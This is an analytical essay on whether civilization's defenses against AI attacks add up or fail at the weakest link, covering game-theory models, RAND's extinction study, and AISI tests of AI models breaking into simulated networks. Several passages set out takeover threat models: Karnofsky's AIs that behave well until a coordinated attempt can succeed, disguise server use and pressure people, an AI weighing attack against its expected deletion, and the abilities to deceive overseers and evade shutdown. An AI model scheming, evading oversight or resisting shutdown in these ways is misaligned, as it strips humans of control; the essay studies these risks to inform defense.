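A strong domain can also protect a weak one if an attacker has to get through the strong one first. Buterin gives the example of fixing cybersecurity, which would rule out a class of scenarios in which a superintelligence hacks its way to power. That fix would not stop someone who already had a pathogen and a way to release it.

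The first loss also has to be survivable. A kingdom that lost a castle to cannon fire could usually fight on and build something better. In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", where one release can kill billions, there may be nobody left to use civilization's strengths in other domains. The historical record is biased because people can study only the losses that somebody survived.

Speed also matters, because defenders had generations to adapt to cannons and may have less time to adapt to AI. Buterin distinguishes the final balance between attack and defense from the transition to it. He thinks the final balance could plausibly be tolerable, but he agreed with Wiblin that the transition could be rocky and said nobody knows how much room for error there is. He put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%.

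Buterin's claim is sound as he stated it, since a weak domain does not always lead to disaster. But Dai's objection requires only one domain where strengths from other domains can't be used, where the first loss is permanent, or where help comes too late. Biology is an obvious candidate, and no general argument that strong domains make up for weak ones can rule it out.

### A total that favors the AIs

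Someone can adopt the aggregate measure and still conclude that AI is extremely dangerous. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky accepts the hardest version of the test, in which AIs must defeat all of humanity combined, and argues that AIs with only human-level ability could pass it. He asks readers to picture a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, and he thinks a similar population of AIs should alarm them too.

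He expects the number of copies to grow from his starting figure of several hundred million. The AIs could earn money and rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the same machines. There might quickly be billions of them, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

Karnofsky argues that AIs belonging to many different companies and governments will not hold one another in check if they have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. The AIs that others count among civilization's defenders would then be working against humans, and the outcome would depend on the numbers and resources of each side.

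A simple headcount shows how much depends on this. Let *H* be the number of working people and *A* the number of AIs, all equally able, and let a share *s* of the AIs attack while the rest defend. The attackers outnumber the defenders when *sA* > *H* + (1 − *s*)*A*, which means

*s* > 1/2 + *H*/(2*A*)

At the upper end of Karnofsky's starting estimate, there is one AI for every ten people. The share of AIs that would have to attack is then 550%, so they would be outnumbered even if all of them attacked. With two AIs per person, more than 75% would have to attack, and with ten per person, more than 55%. Karnofsky's first several hundred million copies would lose if only numbers mattered, so his conclusion depends on the AI population growing first and on most of it acting together.

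Karnofsky thinks switching off the servers would hinder the AIs but not stop them. They could persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He expects most AIs to behave well until a joint attempt could succeed, as people do before a revolution. Building only a few AIs might not help either, since one hostile AI could then copy itself with little competition for server space.

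*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the image of hundreds of millions of AIs turning on their employer leaves out the likely geopolitics and the messiness of real events. That is fair, but the same messiness may disrupt both a plan that depends on millions of copies acting together and a defense that depends on rival governments sharing what they know.

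### Capacity on paper

Someone who favors the weakest-link measure can accept a high estimate of civilization's total strength and still object that little of it will be available where an attack happens. The world's best security engineers, for example, can't help a water utility that has no contact with them.

Kapoor and Narayanan come close to granting this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt new technology, but they note that an attacker can skip that process. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and will be at real risk.

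Kapoor and Narayanan base their answer partly on history. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match, and defenders made them standard tools, helped by deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful. For a brief period in the internet's history, attackers had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

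They also call for AI-assisted security testing in under-defended places, rewards for people who report flaws in more than just technology companies' products, and better screening of synthetic biology orders. They argue that restricting the models instead would give defenders a lead of a few months at most, though others dispute how much defenders could do with that time. Restriction would also depend on a single chokepoint, which could fail as soon as someone found a cheaper way to train capable models.

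This is a reasonable program, but it changes what evaluators can claim from the aggregate measure. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that these efforts are not automatic and need investment and planning. Buterin's defenses also depend on choices that governments have yet to make. An evaluator judging a model this year cannot count protection that nobody has funded. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. On cyber risks, the recent federal effort they could cite in May 2026 was a letter from members of Congress recommending better coordination.

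## How defenses combine, and whether one breach is enough

Whether strength in one place can help another depends on how the defenses combine. In 1983 Hirshleifer compared three rules for how separate people's efforts combine into protection that all of them share. If *n* people contribute efforts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the shared protection *X* can be

- the sum: *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ
- the minimum, or weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
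- the maximum, or best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Hirshleifer's example of the minimum is Anarchia, a circular island prone to flooding. The blog post *Flooding and weak link game* (2012) describes a version in which four people live on the island and each decides how high a dike to build on their own land. The island stays dry if all four build high dikes, but if one builds a low dike, the whole island floods, including the land behind the three high dikes.

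In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian (2004) applies the three rules to computer systems that depend on the work of many programmers and administrators, and illustrates them with a city's walls. The city's safety might depend on the builders' combined labor, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

Attackers often have to pass several barriers in a row, in which case a route's strength is the maximum of its barriers' strengths. Suppose one route to a catastrophe has barriers of strength 10, 40 and 5, and another has barriers of 20 and 25. An attacker needs strength 40 for the first route and 25 for the second, so the threshold is 25. Strengthening the weakest barrier from 5 to 35 would not change that threshold. The weakest-link measure therefore has to be based on the weakest complete route.

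### Who does the work

The three rules also give people different reasons to contribute. Varian shows that under the sum rule, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work and everyone else relies on them. Under the minimum rule, the person with the least to gain relative to their costs sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from building a dike higher than the lowest one.

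If people's costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone who can provide protection very cheaply, which helps under the sum rule, and someone for whom protection is very expensive, which hurts under the minimum rule. Connecting more organizations to a shared network could therefore make it more or less reliable, depending on which rule applies.

Experiments support part of this theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to leave the work to others least often under the minimum rule and most often under the maximum rule. Their results strongly confirmed this when participants chose one after another. When they chose at the same time, they made only some progress toward the ideal.

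These results are encouraging for the islanders, who can look at their neighbors' dikes. They apply less to a water utility with one IT person, which probably lacks money and staff rather than willingness. Varian finds that making people pay for the damage when a weakest-link system fails is generally not enough to produce the best level of effort. A court or regulator has to set a standard of care and charge those who fall below it. That works on owners who could meet the standard but would rather not, while an owner who can't afford to meet it needs help.

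### Five defenses and one attacker

Suppose five defenses have strengths of 45, 30, 15, 8 and 2, which total 100. An attacker with strength 10 fails if the defenses' strengths add together, but easily succeeds if only the weakest defense counts. Doubling the strongest defense from 45 to 90 raises the total to 145 but leaves the minimum at 2.

Many attacks have to breach more than one defense, but not all of them. Let *k* be the number of defenses that have to fail. If the attacker can use its full strength against each defense in turn, the danger threshold is the strength of the *k*-th weakest defense. If it uses up strength in each fight, as an army uses up ammunition, the threshold is the sum of the strengths of the *k* weakest defenses.

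| Defenses that must fail (*k*) | Strength needed if it is reusable | Strength needed if each fight uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 30 | 55 |
| 5 | 45 | 100 |

The attacker needs the full 100 only if it has to beat all five defenses and cannot reuse its strength. An AI can reuse its hacking skill, since it is no worse at the fifth network than at the first, and copies can attack several networks at once. But an attack can also use up money, computing power and secrecy. An AI that depends on staying hidden may be much weaker after its first breach, even though its skill is the same.

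Defenses can also support one another only partly. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyze a formula that covers such cases:

*X* = (*β*₁*x*₁^*ρ* + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The weights *β* set how much each defense counts, and *ρ* controls how far a strong defense makes up for a weak one. With *ρ* = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. It approaches the minimum as *ρ* falls toward minus infinity and the maximum as *ρ* rises toward infinity.

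If each of the five defenses has a weight of one fifth and *ρ* is −1, they combine to about 6.7, so an attacker of strength 10 gets through. Doubling the strongest defense raises the result only to 6.8. Doubling the weakest, from 2 to 4, raises it to just over 10, barely enough to stop the attack. Improving a strong defense therefore helps a little, but improving the weakest helps far more. The spread of disease is plausibly an intermediate case of this kind, because one country's poor controls endanger its neighbors but don't fully determine what happens to them.

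### Long attacks and repeated attempts

Real attacks do not succeed or fail with certainty. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. An attacker who is good at every step is still likely to fail, and the 32-step corporate attack that AISI built for its tests is more than three times as long.

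If the attacker can make 20 independent attempts that nobody notices, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. But if the first failure ends the attempt, perhaps because the police make an arrest or the developer shuts the AI down, the chance stays near 11%. The attacker and the barriers are the same in both cases, and only the defenders' response to a failed attempt differs.

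Even imperfect detection helps. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the attacker's chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 90% to about 54%, and it falls to about 19% if each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign.

Defenders can also concentrate on one step. If they cut an attacker's chance of completing it from 80% to 8%, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time, and even 20 unnoticed attempts give only about a 19% chance of success. Attackers benefit just as much from small improvements across all the steps. At 95% per step, a single attempt succeeds about 60% of the time. At the original 80%, an attacker who can try each step twice without starting over would succeed about 66% of the time. So a modest improvement in an AI's reliability can matter more than it appears to on a test of single steps.

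Independence is a strong assumption. Twenty attempts may all fail for the same reason, such as a method that does not work. An average success rate of 11% might mean that 11% of targets can always be breached and the rest never can, so repeating an attempt on the same target would not help. The attacker would do better to try 20 different targets, and defenders would then need some way to warn one another. If the targets are utilities and a failed attack on one leads to repairs at the other 19, the attacker faces something close to their combined strength, but if nobody reports the attack, each utility has to defend itself alone.

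Recovery matters when an attack requires several defenses to be down at once. The average number down equals the rate at which the attacker disables them multiplied by the average repair time. An attacker who disables one defense every two days will have an average of 0.5 down if repairs take one day, and five if repairs take ten days. An attack that needs three defenses down together is therefore realistic when repairs take ten days but very unlikely to work when they take one.

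The aggregate measure is appropriate when defenders notice failed attempts, warn others and repair the damage before the next breach. When they don't, the weakest-link measure is more accurate, however much the defenders spend in total.

### Attackers who choose their targets

Zhuang and Bier (2007) explain that protecting targets against attack is fundamentally different from protecting them against natural disasters, because attackers can adapt to what defenders build. Attackers also look for the weakest defense. Game theorists model this with a defender who divides resources among several targets and an attacker who decides where to strike.

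Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Even if defense has the advantage on each front, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and defenders sometimes surrender without any effort. By simple multiplication, a defender with a 99% chance of holding each front has about a 37% chance of holding 100 fronts and less than a 1% chance of holding 500, if the attacker strikes them all and the results are independent.

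People's behavior only partly fits the theory. In experiments by Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, participants attacked or defended a network that failed if any one target fell. When the side that spent more on a target always won it, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicted. Choosing at random makes sense because a defender could reinforce a target that the attacker always preferred. When spending more only improved the odds of winning a target, as in Clark and Konrad's model, the theory predicted that attackers would spread their resources equally across the targets, but they still struck a single random one almost 45% of the time.

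Strengthening the weakest target first can be a mistake when targets differ in value. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, and who sometimes prefers a location to stay more vulnerable even when making it safer would cost nothing.

Protecting one target better can increase the defender's expected loss, even when the improvement is free. Suppose an attacker does not care which target they breach. An attack on a power station has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 100, while an attack on a museum has a 60% chance of causing a loss of 10. The attacker chooses the museum because the attack is more likely to succeed, so the defender's expected loss is 6. If a free improvement cuts the museum's risk to 40%, the attacker switches to the power station and the expected loss rises to 50.

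In a separate paper also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2007) describes the general problem that more protection at one location makes attacks at others more likely. Owners who act alone have little reason to consider the danger they shift onto their neighbors. This helps explain why Bier and colleagues find that a defender prefers to allocate resources centrally. The defender also prefers a public allocation to a secret one, because attackers will not avoid a defense they cannot see.

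These models explain why the weakest-link measure counts only critical targets. The museum is the least-defended target but not the most important one. The models are less useful when the loss of any target would be catastrophic, because then no target can serve as a decoy. They also assume the defender knows where the weak spots are, but the owners of exposed controllers often don't.

### What happens when both sides invest more

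AI may increase the resources of both attackers and defenders, so it matters whether the balance between them stays the same when both double their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it often doesn't. In their simplest example, a wall along half a border has much less than half the value of a complete one, because an attacker can walk around it. In the Second World War, Germany attacked France where the Maginot Line, a string of French fortifications, did not reach. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended it, so the defense might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

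They apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that developers and users do not know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them separately and at random. With enough effort to find *A* and *D* flaws respectively, the number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is, on average,

*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

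If an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding ten flaws and each finds two, the attacker ends up with 1.6 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, falls to 1.6 when each finds eight, and reaches zero when each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first but later helps the defender.

The same pattern appears in their model of an invasion. When both sides have few troops, the attacker can concentrate forces at a gap in the line. As both forces grow, the defender can hold every point in strength, while the attacker can usefully crowd only so many troops into one place. The Normandy landings depended on deceiving Germany about where the Allies would land. With far larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible beach more easily.

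Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A point that the defender covers fully is almost safe.
- The defender can eventually cover every point.
- Before that, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage of at least one point.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

The last condition is a weakest-link rule, so the model shows that a defender can sometimes succeed under such a rule. If the attack surface is finite and the defender can cover all of it, no weak spot remains. Clark and Konrad's defender does badly because the number of fronts keeps growing. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether defenders can find and close weaknesses faster than new ones appear.

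In missile defense, they probably can't. Suppose each defending missile has probability *P* of hitting the incoming missile it aims at, and each incoming missile that survives has probability *Q* of hitting the target. With *A* incoming missiles and *D* defending ones, the expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If the defender fires two missiles at each incoming one, with *P* at one half and *Q* at 1, a quarter of the incoming missiles get through on average. That means 2.5 hits from ten missiles and 25 from a hundred. The defender could escape this pattern only by firing so many missiles that they would interfere with and destroy one another.

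The long-run result for software is more hopeful, but it rests on simplifications. The model has a single round, so it leaves out changes over time, such as new flaws appearing during the search. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, although the flaw must still be repaired at every site that runs the software. If both sides' automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula implies.

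The model fits a neglected utility poorly mainly because it assumes that attacker and defender put in equal effort. Suppose the system still has ten flaws, but the utility can find and repair only one. If the attacker goes from finding two flaws to finding all ten, the expected number of usable flaws rises from 1.8 to 9. Investment across the whole economy could be well within the range that favors defense while this utility becomes steadily easier to attack.

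### How many defenses have to fail

The value of *k* depends on the outcome. At one extreme, *k* is 1 in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", where a single release can kill billions. Human extinction is close to the other extreme because, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments, and people's efforts to understand and respond to it would also have to fail. Survival of the species follows something like Hirshleifer's maximum rule, because it is enough for one sufficiently large group to live through the disaster.

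Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this extreme in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they excluded global catastrophes and social collapse that would leave survivors.

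The team looked at three routes:

**Nuclear war.** The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI could launch them all, some people would most likely survive. People are too numerous and spread out for direct attack to kill everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

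A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly 100%, but the AI would still have to find and kill communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

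**Geoengineering.** Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although they could not say how an AI would be instrumental in causing it.

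The routes differ in how much being spread out protects people. Distance helps a great deal against nuclear weapons and somewhat against disease, as long as isolated groups stay isolated. It does not help against a change to the atmosphere, which every community depends on. Communities that all depend on the same thing count as one defense, however many there are.

The report also lists four things an AI would need for any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists similar abilities that current systems lack, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. It cites the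 judgment in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

The four requirements are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance that all are met. If each had an even chance, multiplying would give about 6%. But a more capable AI would probably be better at deception, at controlling machinery and at running without help, so it could meet several requirements at once. RAND's routes could also combine. The report notes that a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centers followed.

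The study's narrow scope limits what it can show about AI takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an advanced AI need not restrict itself to these three routes, and that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A commenter replied that RAND had chosen to study methods of extinction, and that the critics had changed the subject to loss of control.

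Each is right about the question it addresses. RAND gives good reasons to think that *k* is very high for direct extinction, at least by nuclear war. The Observatory shows that *k* could be much lower for a takeover, because people may give up long before most of their defenses have failed. The Dutch example understates the force needed, since the German army had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. But a high threshold for killing everyone does not imply a high threshold for ruling them, and neither threshold is much help in judging the risk of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions.

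### What an attacker has to lose

A short calculation shows when Buterin's point about deterrence by partial failure holds. Let *V* be what the attacker can expect if it does nothing, *W* the value of winning and *L* the value of failing. An attack with probability *p* of success is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*V* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

If *W* is 100 and *L* is 0, an AI that is already doing well, with *V* at 90, should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. The risk of a partial failure can be enough to deter the attack. If the AI has a 60% chance of complete victory and a 40% chance of a half-finished war worth 20 to it, attacking is worth 68 on average, less than the 90 it gets by leaving people alone.

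A defense can be useful against such an AI even if it would probably fail, because raising the chance that something goes wrong, or that someone notices, may be enough to deter it. Having many different defenses is especially valuable, since the AI has to be confident of overcoming all of them, including any it does not know about. This favors the aggregate measure, but only if the AI estimates its chances accurately. An AI that overrates itself may attack anyway and do great damage before it loses.

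For an attacker with nothing to lose, *V* may be no higher than *L*, in which case any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. The 11% chance of success in the ten-step example would deter an AI in a comfortable position, but not a terrorist who accepts death or an AI that expects its developer to delete it tomorrow.

Varian reaches a related result in a model where the chance of failure depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter it. If the defender's relative cost is higher, it has to make the greatest effort it can. An attacker who values success enough will therefore force the defender to make that effort, however much the attack costs.

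## Computer networks and unpatched infrastructure

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws leaves out how long owners take to install patches, which at some water utilities is years. The harm a modestly capable AI system can do to computer infrastructure depends on this delay as well as on the system's skill.

### From a flaw to a breach

A software flaw usually passes through four stages. Someone discovers it, and an attacker builds an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to make the software do something its owner does not want. The software's maker writes a patch to correct the flaw, and each owner then installs the patch. A published patch reveals to attackers roughly where the flaw was, so an owner who installs it late may be in more danger after the patch appears than before.

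One company can find a flaw and write a patch for millions of customers, but installing it is often up to each customer. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. They also cite a 2017 study in which specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. A business that installed patches within two weeks was therefore often ahead of the attackers, but that margin disappears if AI can write exploits much faster.

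Many breaches need no flaw in the code. An owner may keep a factory password or connect a machine to the internet by mistake. Software makers cannot patch these errors, so the owner has to notice and correct them.

Water plants, power stations and hospitals often patch late, sometimes for good reasons. A treatment plant has to keep running, so it can't restart its computers overnight as an office can. Industrial controllers and hospital equipment may stay in service long after their makers stop supporting them, and a faulty update could stop a pump or a medical device. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell says older operational systems may be unable to run modern protection. Engineers designed many of the older systems in the energy sector without expecting them to be connected to the internet.

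Money is another reason. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), complains of "tech on the cheap" in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. He describes owners who postpone upgrades and keep obsolete systems running for one more year.

Well-staffed organizations also sometimes have to add defenses slowly, for reasons that don't delay attackers. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, note that Microsoft advises customers to watch a new protective setting for 30 days before letting it block anything, because it might interrupt legitimate work.

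### AISI's tests against undefended networks

AISI deliberately made its first two ranges (simulated networks) easy targets. The 32-step corporate attack that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026 started after the attacker had gained access. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

In April, Mythos Preview could not complete the other range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this failure was weak evidence of the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network that ran ordinary office computers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished the attack in May. Developers can therefore change what a model can attack without releasing a new model.

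| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Corporate, 32 steps | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Industrial, 7 steps | None |
| Mythos Preview (May) | Corporate, 32 steps | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (May) | Industrial, 7 steps | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | Corporate, 32 steps | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (December) | Zero Energy, hardened | None |
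| GPT-6 Astra (December) | Zero Energy, hardened | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy, hardened | 12 of 12 |

The scores on the two easy ranges probably understate what the models could do, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. But neither range had active defenders.

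### A hardened network with nobody on guard

In December AISI partly filled this gap. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate from one another, and it has a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual computers. The NCSC helped review the design.

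AISI gave the models one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and did not tell them how to do it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems, and they built or repaired their own tools.

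The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's software lacked the latest patches, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network than of whether they could get in.

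Zero Energy also had no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion, so it was only partly a hardened target. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

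*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is more reassuring for well-protected organizations. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. On short tests of single skills, it scored 100% at vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. A watchful defender would test evasion most, so AISI's success rates might fall considerably on a monitored network.

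A short calculation shows how much guards could matter. Suppose an attacker never fails at any of 32 steps, but defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each one. If the steps are independent, the attacker finishes with probability

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. With a 2% chance of detection per step the figure is 52%, and with 10% it is 3%. Even mediocre monitoring can stop most long attacks, provided somebody acts on the alarm.

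Prinos and Brush saw this by accident when they ran an automated attack program against a small test network protected by Microsoft's commercial security software. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs caused the software to treat new activity as more suspicious, and it locked accounts, isolated machines and cut off the attacker's actions. Several runs in a row produced almost no results, so the researchers began clearing the old alerts between runs.

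Commercial protection often does worse than this. Prinos and Brush cite a study of 11 products in which most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks researchers tried. In another study, security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, concerned real attacks. A utility with one IT person can't pay for the staff and software that a bank can use to find them.

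### Finding flaws and building exploits

AI improves some stages from flaw to breach faster than others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence up to June, separates finding flaws from building exploits. The research group combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploit building. On that combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

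The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software before attackers had similar tools. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Logan Graham of Anthropic said that within weeks these companies found "many thousands" of flaws they judged serious. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

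But the program also came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

By contrast, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other programs use to transfer data, and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model had found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools.

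Curl may be close to the favorable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where defenders have found so many flaws that a stronger attacker gains little. The AI model may instead have missed the remaining flaws, and one library is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that defenders can find nearly all the serious flaws in a well-maintained program, leaving few for even a much better exploit builder to use.

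This works less well for a utility's particular collection of equipment. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at reading code, but that access to the running system often mattered more. Many weaknesses arise only from how an owner configures and connects components that are each safe on their own. Owners have an advantage here because they can give a defensive AI full access to their own systems. AISI gave an AI this access to a test version of its research platform, and in two weeks its engineering, security and cyber teams found and fixed several real configuration problems.

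### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Neither Graham's "many thousands" nor Epoch's count measures how many customers have installed a patch. Finding more vulnerabilities can temporarily make customers who are slow to install patches less safe.

Suppose an organization's software gets three serious patches a week, and each takes two weeks to install. The organization then has six known flaws open at any time. If patches appear 3.6 times as often, matching the rise Epoch found in May, the number of open flaws grows to about 22. To get back to six, the organization has to install each patch in less than four days. The NCSC now tells organizations to deal with flaws in hours.

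The surge may be temporary. Once companies have worked through a backlog of old flaws, discoveries could slow, as they have at curl. An organization that gets through the surge and installs the patches might then have fewer flaws than it started with. An owner whose controllers no longer receive patches will go through the same surge without that reduction in flaws.

### Organizations at the trailing edge

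Murphy and Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" if they depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to follow ordinary good practice. Leading-edge organizations, such as the largest technology companies, can quickly turn a research result into better protection. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program and repaired it before release.

People who buy Apple's phones or run their services on Google's computers benefit from what those companies spend on security, much as the aggregate measure assumes. But most organizations also use software and equipment that no large company maintains. Murphy and Stone argue that the usual theory of the offense-defense balance fits these organizations badly, because it assumes that defenders respond to danger by investing. Many of them spend seriously on security only after someone has attacked them.

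Leaving systems unpatched has sometimes been reasonable. Skilled attackers were scarce, and some could earn a comfortable living at a software company without risking arrest. Vulnerable organizations far outnumbered the people able to attack them, so most were never worth attacking.

A simple version of the calculation shows why this may change. Let *C* be the cost of an attack, *q* the chance that it pays, and *V* the payment if it does. The attack is profitable when

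*V* > *C* / *q*

Suppose a human team spends $20,000 per attempt and one attempt in ten succeeds. The team will ignore any victim worth less than $200,000. If an AI cuts the cost per attempt to $200 and the success rate stays the same, every victim worth more than $2,000 becomes a target. A run cost AISI $168, which makes a fall of this size conceivable, but that figure excludes the costs of finding a way in, getting past a developer's safeguards and collecting a ransom without being caught.

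Murphy and Stone predicted that cheaper attacks would reach more organizations and that attackers would develop exploits sooner. Cheaper attacks alone would expose trailing-edge organizations, because so many of their weaknesses are already known.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Events have supported the prediction about cost most clearly. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with automated tools that security professionals built for legitimate testing. The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

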